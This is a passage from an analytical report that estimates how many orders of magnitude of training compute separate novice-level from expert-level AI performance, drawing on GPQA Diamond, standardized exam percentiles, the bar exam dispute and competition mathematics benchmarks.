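Neither o1 nor o3 has a published training compute, so these dates alone don't show how much compute it took to reach the expert lines. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several other models. The table compares those models' scores, as measured by Vals AI, with the scores predicted by the 12-point line through Llama 3.1-405B.

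| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 52% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 58% | 72% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 64% | 88% |

Epoch AI labels the estimates for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 speculative and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet low-precision. It gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on Anthropic's comments about training cost. Even at the top of that range, the trend would predict only 56%.

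Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the PhDs' score with slightly less compute than Llama 3.1-405B, and with about a fortieth of the 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP that the trend predicted. Extended reasoning explains only part of this gap. With it switched off, the model scored 67.4%, which is 17 points above the trend's prediction and within 3 points of the PhDs. Grok 4 passed the validators' score with about 4% of the 10^28 FLOP that the trend predicted. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, so no known model has come near that amount of compute.

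The raw width from chance to the expert lines was therefore much smaller along the frontier than the slope implied. Llama 2-70B scored exactly 25%, which is chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the PhDs' line, is 1.6 OOMs above it, compared with the 3.7 calculated from the slope. Grok 4, which passed the validators' line, is 2.8 OOMs above it, compared with a calculated 4.7. The true widths may be smaller still, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 both overshot these lines and weaker models might have reached them.

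By 2026, models routinely beat the validators. Vals AI tested eight Claude models from that year, and all scored between 86% and 93%. If scores had followed the trend, the best model would only just have matched the PhDs' 69.7% in autumn 2026.

### Invalid questions and the top of the scale

By June 2026 the best models scored about 94%. LabIndex, which compiles benchmark results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.1% and GPT-5.5 at 93.5%. Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new releases, had three models at about 95% when it last updated its list in September 2026. Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% in October. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thought it had held out well. He said in the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that it was only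 really saturated in winter 2025, two years after its release, despite a big jump in scores around the release of o1.

Some Diamond questions probably have no valid answer, so scores above a certain level are not meaningful. LabIndex reports Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid and that at least 90% are valid. Someone who knew the answer to every valid question and guessed on those 16 would score about 94% on average.

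Other checks found fewer problems. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs in a relevant field, checked the solutions to the Diamond questions. The team set aside seven questions, 3.5% of the total, because its specialists disagreed with the original writers. An original validator had already doubted several of those seven. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of many models to look for doubtful answer keys and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On those six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on an answer other than the official one. The official answers may be wrong, or the stronger models may have chosen wrong options that GPQA's writers designed to tempt people who half understand the subject.

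Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. The share is uncertain because specialists may have picked the official answer for the wrong reason, and because a flawed question can still have a recognisable answer. One physics question in the set contains a wrong formula and loosely worded terms, yet a physicist told Rein that the intended option could be identified from conditions that any correct answer has to satisfy.

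Invalid questions also lower the expert baseline. If 8% of the questions are invalid and the PhDs OpenAI recruited scored no better than chance on those, the PhDs scored about 74% on the valid ones. At 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, correcting for this adds a third of an order of magnitude to the compute needed to match them.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so it missed about seven questions. If 16 questions were invalid, it must have chosen the official answer on at least nine of them, where blind guessing would get about four. Fewer than 16 may be invalid, as the other two checks suggest. The model could also have seen the answers in its training data. Another possibility, which Rein expected, is that models scoring above the ceiling are getting better at predicting the mistakes that question writers make.

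## Standardized and professional exams: percentiles among human test-takers

MMLU and GPQA each come with two human scores, one for novices and one for experts. For exams that many people take, researchers can often find the percentile of every possible score, which is the share of test-takers who scored lower. For example, a score of 163 on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, is at the 88th percentile. This lets researchers set a human baseline at the median, the top tenth or the top hundredth of test-takers, and compare exams that use different scales.

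Exam percentiles, however, compare only people who chose to sit the exam. The median LSAT candidate hopes to go to law school and has usually studied for the test, so the gap between the median and the 90th percentile is the gap between an ordinary candidate and a very good one. Going from matching a layperson to matching an expert should take a larger increase in training compute than closing that gap.

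### The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 percentiles

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on about 30 exams and contests, using recent past papers or practice tests. It hired experienced graders to mark the essays that called for good writing. It converted the marks to each exam's own scale and looked up most of the percentiles in published score distributions. If the training data contained some of an exam's questions, OpenAI ran the exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score. It tested GPT-4 with and without the questions' images because GPT-3.5 could read only text.

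| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT reading and writing | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT math | 590 (70th) | 690 (89th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE quantitative | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE verbal | 154 (63rd) | 165 (96th) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE writing | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
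| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0th–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |

The SAT is a US college entrance exam, the GRE (Graduate Record Examination) is used for graduate school admission, and the AP (Advanced Placement) exams test college-level courses taught in high schools. AP results are percentile ranges because the exams have only five grades and many test-takers share each one.

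GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranged from zero on the GRE writing and English literature exams to 80 percentile points on the bar exam. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. This makes it easier to place the results on a scaling curve, since the usual compute formula counts only pretraining.

### What developers have reported since

Later reports mostly dropped the percentiles. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists scaled LSAT and GRE scores next to OpenAI's. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, scored 161 on the LSAT, the same as GPT-4 without images. Meta published accuracy or scaled scores for Llama 3. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 ranked the model against people, but on programming and mathematics contests.

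By then, models were scoring near the maximum on the older exams. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT, which was released after their training data ended. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. GPT-5 missed one and would still have received 180, the maximum score. The median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, answered 56% and 53% of the questions correctly.

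Reasoning at length before answering adds only a little to GPT-5's accuracy on the LSAT. Switching it off lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5% on ten older tests. The LSAT can no longer measure the effect of further compute, because the best models already get the top score.

### One standard deviation per order of magnitude

Percentiles are awkward to plot against compute because they are unevenly spaced. Going from the 89th to the 99th percentile takes a much larger improvement in score than going from the 50th to the 60th. Ryan Greenblatt therefore converts percentiles into standard deviations first in his essay for Redwood Research, which is the source of the guess that a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an improvement of about one standard deviation. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell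 curve), each percentile corresponds to a fixed number of SDs above or below the average, called z.

On the LSAT, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile, 0.25 SDs below average, and GPT-4 scored at the 83rd, 0.95 SDs above average, so the gap is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt used GPT-4's results without images so that they would be comparable to GPT-3.5's. The same calculation gives gaps of 0.5 SDs on the SAT (averaging its two parts), 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP Calculus. The mean of the five gaps is 1.2 SDs.

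The other half of the calculation is the difference in compute. OpenAI disclosed neither model's training compute. Greenblatt relies on an estimate that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth as much as GPT-4, which fits with OpenAI having charged about a twentieth as much per token for it. He thinks OpenAI made GPT-3.5 smaller than was ideal for its training budget, to keep it cheap to run. A well-proportioned model might have matched it with less compute still, so he puts the gap in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs:

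SDs per OOM = (z of GPT-4 − z of GPT-3.5) / OOMs between them

1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 and 1.2 / 1 = 1.2

Greenblatt rounds this to about 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude, with big error bars. He also sees gains of about 1 standard deviation between successive OpenAI reasoning models on contest problems.

The compute width is the human gap divided by this rate. The 90th percentile is 1.28 SDs above the median, and the 99th is 2.33 SDs above. At 1 SD per OOM, the widths are therefore 1.28 and 2.33 OOMs of effective compute. At 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, they are 1.1 to 1.6 OOMs for the 90th percentile and 1.9 to 2.9 OOMs for the 99th.

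That range understates the uncertainty because it averages over exams that give very different results. The distance from the median to the 90th percentile would be 2.6 to 3.8 OOMs based on the SAT alone and 0.7 to 1.0 based on AP Calculus alone. Greenblatt's five exams also leave out the extremes of OpenAI's table. GPT-4 was at least 2.8 SDs better than GPT-3.5 on the biology olympiad but no better on GRE writing, where the method would give an infinite distance.

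### Ceilings, wide grade bands and the bell curve

Greenblatt warns that the verbal GRE gap may be too low because GPT-4 scored close to the maximum. OpenAI computed its GRE scores by multiplying accuracy by 40 and adding 130, so GPT-4's 165 means it got 87.5% of the marks. That score is at the 96th percentile but only five points below the maximum of 170. With images, GPT-4 scored 169, and its lead over GPT-3.5 grew from 1.4 to 2.0 SDs. Rounding also matters near the top, since a reported "99th percentile" could be anything from 98.5 to 99.5, a range of 0.4 SDs.

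The AP Calculus figure has a different problem because each grade covers a range of percentiles. A grade of 1 covers the bottom 7% of candidates, and a grade of 4 covers the 43rd to 59th percentiles. Greenblatt's 1.9 SDs is close to the gap between the middles of the two bands, but the true gap could be as small as 1.3 SDs, or much larger if GPT-3.5 was near the very bottom.

The GRE scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* allow a check that doesn't depend on guessing OpenAI's compute. Llama 3.1 8B scored 149 on the verbal section, and both the 70B and 405B models scored 166. Extending the line between the two text-only results in OpenAI's table puts these scores at roughly the 38th and 97th percentiles, a gap of 2.2 SDs. The 70B model took 0.94 OOMs more training compute than the 8B, which gives 2.3 SDs per OOM. The 405B model took another 0.78 OOMs and did not raise the score. The average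 over the whole span is 1.3 SDs per OOM, which is close to Greenblatt's figure but not to the rate in either step.

The normality assumption is harder to check. A percentile is only a rank, and converting it into SDs assumes that ability follows a bell curve. Published exam scores do look roughly normal, but partly because exam boards scale them that way. The assumed shape makes little difference for candidates near the middle but can determine the result at the top. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with human players, places OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 in the top 5% of people by assuming normal scores. The two models scored 2.14 and 2.10, and the best human player scored 1.80, so the percentile comes from the assumed curve rather than from people with similar scores.

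Greenblatt offers an alternative based on rank, in which each OOM improves a model's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th best. He pairs this with 1.2 SDs per OOM in the normal model. In both cases, the gain is in addition to running more copies of the model, somewhat faster. The two versions nearly agree on going from the top 10% to the top 1%, which takes 0.9 OOMs in the SD version and 0.8 in the rank version. They differ more on going from the top 1% to the top 0.01%, which takes 1.2 OOMs in the SD version and 1.5 in the rank version. Greenblatt suspects that the SD version is too fast near the top of the human range and that the rank version is too slow beyond it.

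### Estimates from brains and from Go

Brains offer a completely different route to the same number. Greenblatt starts from the finding that people whose brains are 1 SD larger have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. One SD of brain size is about 12% of its volume. Since 1.12 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly 10, a tenfold larger brain would be 20 SDs larger:

20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ per OOM

This estimate treats brain volume as if it were training compute. In machine learning, a developer who makes a model ten times larger should also give it about ten times more data, which takes 100 times the compute. If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to 100 times the compute, the estimate halves to 3 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute. Greenblatt's overall range is 2 to 6.

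He gives the result little weight, though it raises his best guess somewhat. People with larger brains may also have other advantages that help them think, such as youth or fewer harmful mutations, in which case 6 is too high. On the other hand, a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from, whereas developers can scale up both. A more basic problem is that the 0.3 comes from people whose brains differ by a few SDs, and the calculation extrapolates it to 20 SDs.

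tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the number of neurons in the cortex instead. The calculation has four steps:

1. Neuron counts vary between people with an SD of 10% to 17%. The post takes 17%.
2. Brain volume, a stand-in for neuron count, explains 5% to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. The post takes 5%. If neurons had to explain all of the variance, their SD would have to be 1/√0.05 = 4.47 times larger, or 76%.
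3. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SDs above the median, and so would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the median "effective" neuron count.
4. A language model with six times the parameters needs about 36 times the compute to train well, since the data should grow too. That is about 1.5 OOMs.

At 1 SD per OOM, the same 6.5 SDs would take 6.5 OOMs. tickybob calls this a toy model that is easy to poke holes in, and commenters criticized it. Raphael Roche pointed out that training doesn't change the number of neurons in a language model, so what matters is how they connect. niplav questioned the assumption that ability is normally distributed, because its upper tail would be much longer if the ingredients of intelligence multiply instead of adding up. tickybob replied that intelligence test results look close to normal, and Mo Putera answered that test publishers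 rescale the results to make them so.

The additive version can't be right at the lower end, because it gives anyone more than 1.3 SDs below the median, about 9% of people, a negative number of effective neurons. Multiplying by 1.76 for each SD avoids this and gives the genius 39 times the median count, which corresponds to 3.2 OOMs of compute, twice the original answer. The two versions are much closer between the median and the 99th percentile, where adding gives 0.9 OOMs and multiplying gives 1.1.

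Greenblatt also looked at AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program that learned by playing against itself. In one training run, it improved from around the level of the 1,000th best human player at hour 15 to somewhat better than the best at hour 40. That is about 1.9 SDs for slightly less than three times the compute, or around 4 SDs per OOM. However, progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and the larger final version seems to have needed more compute to make the same gain. He settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM.

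| Basis of the estimate | SDs per OOM | Median to 90th percentile (OOMs) | Median to 99th percentile (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mean of five exams | 0.8–1.2 | 1.1–1.6 | 1.9–2.9 |
| The same models, SAT only | 0.3–0.5 | 2.6–3.8 | 4.7–7.0 |
| The same models, AP Calculus only | 1.3–1.9 | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–1.2 |
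| Neuron counts, tickybob's version | varies | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The exam estimates deserve the most weight for language models because they are based on tests of language models. The brain-based estimates concern a system that learns differently and from far less text, and no one has tested the effect of scaling a brain tenfold.

### The bar exam dispute

The most famous percentile OpenAI reported was GPT-4's 90th on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 scored 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays, for a total of 298.

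OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find one. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and the team that ran the exam for OpenAI had mentioned only a chart from a recent sitting. The closest match Martínez found was the Illinois chart for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Compared with the July candidates, GPT-4 was at the 68th percentile.

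Martínez then estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates and among those who passed, again assuming a normal distribution. Martínez took the first-timers' average, 287.6, from official data and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate and pass mark. For those who passed, Martínez excluded everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Median score | Score at the 90th percentile |
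|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | about 90th | 264 | 300 |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 282 | 320 |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 288 | about 332 |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | about 301 | 340 |

The paper's abstract gives 48th for GPT-4 among those who passed, but that is the table's value for a score of 300.

The researchers who first reported the 90th percentile rejected the lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez has the stronger argument about February, since a chart made up mostly of people who had already failed is a poor guide to candidates in general. Which of the other groups to use depends on the question. Martínez told lawyers at a continuing education course that first-time candidates are the fairest comparison, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, according to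 Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

The compute needed to reach the 90th percentile depends a good deal on the comparison group. GPT-4 scored 2 points below the 90th percentile among February candidates and 42 points below it among those who passed. It scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5, or 57 to 85 points per OOM using Greenblatt's compute gap between the two models. If that rate continued above GPT-4's score, gaining 42 more points would take another 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs.

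The gap between the median and the 90th percentile changes much less, because both scores are higher in a stronger group. It is 36 to 44 points in all four groups, or about 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs. That is around half of what Greenblatt's five exams suggest, because GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was unusually large on the bar exam. The gap is wider across groups. The median February candidate is 76 points, or 0.9 to 1.3 OOMs, below the 90th percentile of those who passed.

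Martínez accepts GPT-4's multiple-choice score. In a replication with 50 runs, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. But depending on the prompt, it would have been at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates on this half of the exam (with a bare request to answer the question) or the 87th (with worked examples and careful instructions). The difference is nearly 0.8 SDs, about the gain expected from a sixfold increase in compute under Greenblatt's method.

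The essay score is less certain. The graders were lawyers without training in marking the bar exam, and they had no official rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers that Maryland's examiners had published as successful, but whose marks were not reported. The graders also knew at first that they were reading a model's work, though independent lawyers who later marked blinded samples gave scores at least as high. If the 140 is accurate, GPT-4's essays were at the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 15th of those who passed. If the true score was nine points lower, they would be at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates and below the 5th of those who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed comfortably, since it had 28 points to spare.

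Newer models have also done better on multiple choice than on written law papers. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams for Indian law schools and courts. On three written papers, five graders each gave it a lower total than the human candidate they marked alongside it, averaging 203 points against 228. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had eight models write essays for the Thai bar exam and compared their marks with those of 42 students. Five of the models scored at or below the students' median. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 20 out of 30, about 1.7 standard deviations above the students' average and one point below the top student.

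## Competition mathematics: from six university students to the International Olympiad

The human baselines for the best-known dataset of competition mathematics come from six people, whereas exams such as the LSAT let researchers compare a model with thousands of candidates.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from US high school contests, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. In one problem, the solver counts the different pairs of marbles that can be picked from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Level 1 includes the opening questions of a middle school contest, and Level 5 includes problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME),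 which is open only to strong contestants.

Unlike on MMLU and GPQA, solvers have to write their own answers, so guessing scores close to zero and the novice baseline is well above chance.

### The six students

Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave them to six university students. The students had one hour, or three minutes per problem, and did all calculations by hand.

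| Student | Correct out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 | 40% |
| Ambivalent about mathematics | 13 | 65% |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70% |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75% |
| Perfect score on a national contest, several times at the US olympiad | 18 | 90% |
| Three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% |

The lowest scorer was a PhD student in computer science, so even the "novice" had far more training than the crowd workers who took MMLU. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought an expert with enough time could get everything right, so the 90% score depends partly on the time limit.

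Later comparisons use the lowest and highest scores, 40% and 90%, as the novice and expert baselines, although 20 questions give only a rough estimate of either. If the novice baseline were the ambivalent student's 65%, the gap to the expert would be 25 points instead of 50, and the compute width would be half as large.

### The forecast of 10^35 parameters

In 2021, models scored far below all of these students. The best one, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 6.9% of the problems. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a smaller GPT-2 the whole worked solution except the final answer, it still got only about 40% right.

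Larger models did little better. The team trained four sizes of GPT-2 on practice exercises and then on MATH itself. The score rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion. If accuracy kept rising in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, they estimated, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. The scores of the smallest and largest models reproduce that figure:

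(6.9 − 5.4) / log10(1.5 / 0.1) = 1.28 points per OOM of parameters

(40 − 6.9) / 1.28 = 26 OOMs

1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35 parameters

The forecast overestimated the model size needed by more than 23 orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1-405B has 4 × 10^11 parameters, and in Epoch AI's tests it scored 45% on the Level 5 problems alone. The four GPT-2 models spanned little more than one order of magnitude in size, and the forecast extended their trend across another 26. All four were also at the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, where the slope is a poor guide to later improvement.

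Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect anyone to build such a model. They used the number to argue that progress on MATH would need new methods as well as bigger models, and that part of the argument held up much better.

Forecasters also underestimated progress, though by much less. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, wrote in August 2021 that forecasters expected a best score of 52% in 2025, which he found surprisingly high. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8%.

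### The first model past 40%

Google's Minerva passed 40% in June 2022. Google built it by further training PaLM, its general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and research papers, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
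|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the majority vote, Minerva generated up to 256 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. This works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so incorrect solutions are less likely than correct ones to agree.

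The medium-sized Minerva gained 23 points from the extra training and another 16 from voting, while making PaLM more than 60 times larger had added only 7. Minerva also reasoned step by step before giving its answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution.

PaLM's scores also show how unstable the 2021 extrapolation was. They rise by about 4 points per OOM of parameters, compared with 1.28 for GPT-2. With PaLM's slope, the same straight-line method would predict 40% at about 10^19 parameters. That is 16 OOMs fewer than the original forecast, but still far too many.

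The training compute Minerva needed to match the lowest-scoring student is hard to estimate. By the 6ND formula, the extra training of the 62-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, on top of the compute Google had already used to train PaLM. The formula also leaves out the compute that voting added at test time. GPT-4 passed the 40% mark without voting, scoring 42.5% with a single answer per problem, according to *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023). Its estimated training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

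By the end of 2024, the best score on the full MATH test had passed 90%, which is at the expert end. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 led by then, and Epoch AI had no estimate of o1's training compute. There is therefore a compute estimate for a model that passed the novice baseline on this test, but none for the models at the expert end.

### Scores on the hardest level

Epoch AI has tested many models on Level 5 alone, which allows a direct estimate of the slope.

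| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 46% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 39% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
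| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 45% |

Across all the models it evaluated, Epoch AI found a gain of about 17 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, with much more scatter than on GPQA Diamond. At that rate, the 50 points between the lowest-scoring student and the medallist would take about 2.9 OOMs (50 / 17). Comparing pairs of Meta's models gives different estimates.

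| Models that set the slope | Points per OOM | Width from 40% to 90% (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| All models in Epoch AI's data | 17 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 13 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 16 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 9 | 5.7 |

The compute needed to match the novice is even less certain than the slope. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B were trained with the same amount of compute and released three months apart, but Llama 3.1-70B scored 17 points higher, a gain equivalent to one OOM of compute on Epoch AI's trend. GPT-4 scored 19 points below the 40% baseline. At 17 points per OOM, a similar model would have needed about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP to reach it. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored above 40% with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. These two estimates of the compute needed to match the same student differ by more than 2 OOMs, nearly as much as the estimated gap between matching the novice and matching the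 expert.

No model with a compute estimate in these data came within 30 points of the expert baseline. Extending the 17-point trend from Llama 3.1-405B puts 90% at about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is far too high, judging by OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 81% in September 2024. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o1-mini, but the trend does not reach 81% until 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute of Grok 4, which came out almost a year later. As on GPQA, reinforcement learning raised scores much faster than pretraining compute alone would have done.

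### Scores from all levels on a Level 5 curve

The widths above also use human baselines from later collections, which mislabel the students' 40% and 90% as Level 5 scores. The students answered problems from all five levels and would probably have scored lower on the hardest level alone.

GPT-4 scored 42.5% on the whole test but 21% on Level 5, although the two results come from different evaluations. It had therefore matched the lowest-scoring student on the whole test, but on the Level 5 curve it appears to be 1.1 OOMs short of doing so.

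If the student's score fell in the same proportion as GPT-4's, the novice baseline on Level 5 would be about 20%. The width would then be 70 / 17 = 4.1 OOMs if the medallist still scored 90%, or 3.5 OOMs if the medallist dropped to 80%. The size of this correction is a guess, because nobody has given Level 5 alone to people like these students. But the correction fairly clearly makes the width larger, since a student who dislikes mathematics should lose more points on hard problems than an Olympiad medallist does.

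### The AIME and a mock version of it

AIME entrants are closer to a real exam population. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999 and no partial credit. They qualify by doing well on an earlier national contest. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs both, invited about the top 11% of the 2026 AIME entrants to its two national olympiads, according to MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026).

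Even these students solve less than half of the paper on average. Wikipedia's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* lists average scores between 4.3 and 6.2 out of 15 (29% to 42%) for the 2023 to 2025 papers. The median on both 2025 papers was 6.

Models have since reached nearly full marks. According to *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 99.5% of the 2025 AIME problems with one attempt at each. It could run Python code, whereas human entrants may not use a calculator. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's training compute. Some models may also have scored higher because they had seen the problems in training, since old AIME papers are widely available online.

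Epoch AI's version of the test uses 45 newer and less widely known questions from three unofficial exams, which students of the olympiad coach Evan Chen wrote for his training programme, OTIS. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* places them between MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath in difficulty. Researchers quote human baselines of 53% for the average participant and 93% for the best one.

Both figures match only one of the three exams. In the *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report* (Chen, 2025), the 82 official entrants to the first 2025 exam averaged 8.0 out of 15 (53%), and the best scored 14 (93%). The table below adds the averages for the other two exams, calculated from the score tables in that report and in the *OTIS Mock AIME 2024 Report*.

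| Exam | Entrants | Average out of 15 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME 2024 | 92 | 6.3 (42%) | 15 |
| Mock AIME 2025, first paper | 82 | 8.0 (53%) | 14 |
| Mock AIME 2025, second paper | 115 | 8.9 (59%) | 13 |

With each paper weighted equally, the average is 52%, and the three best scores add up to 42 out of 45, or 93% again. The quoted baselines are therefore about right for the whole benchmark, although the upper one may not be any one person's score.

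The entrants behind these baselines were unusually strong. According to the exam's website, *The OTIS Mock AIME*, the exam is generally two to four problems harder than the real AIME, yet its entrants scored higher on average than AIME entrants did in the same years. Anyone can download the exam and send in answers, so the entrants are mostly people who like solving hard problems in their free time. The "average" baseline of 53% is well above the roughly 41% that the average entrant scored on the real AIME in 2025.

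### The Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), national teams of school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. About a twelfth of the contestants win gold. In 2024 the gold threshold was 29 points out of 42. According to the IMO's results page, a US contestant with exactly 29 points shared 47th place, ahead of 92.5% of the field.

That year, two specialised Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, one point short of gold. In 2025 Google's Gemini, using a mode called Deep Think, scored 35 points, which IMO coordinators certified as gold-medal standard. Garre and colleagues also list a gold-level score on the 2025 problems for DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

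According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, every AI system failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest, at the 2025 Olympiad, but several systems got a perfect 42 in 2026. Shanghai hosted the 2026 Olympiad, which had 666 contestants from 117 teams. Two of the six US contestants got perfect scores, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

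The date when AI matched a gold medallist depends on the test. On MATH, a medallist with three minutes per problem scored 90%, and models had passed that by the end of 2024. AI did not reach gold at the Olympiad until July 2025. The medallist lost some marks on MATH to careless slips under time pressure, so a model could match that score without being able to solve the problems that win medals.

Google has not published the training compute of Gemini Deep Think, so the Olympiad result cannot be plotted against training compute. The table instead gives a rough estimate based on elapsed time, applying Redwood Research's growth rate of 1.2 effective OOMs a year from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the model that matched the lowest-scoring student.

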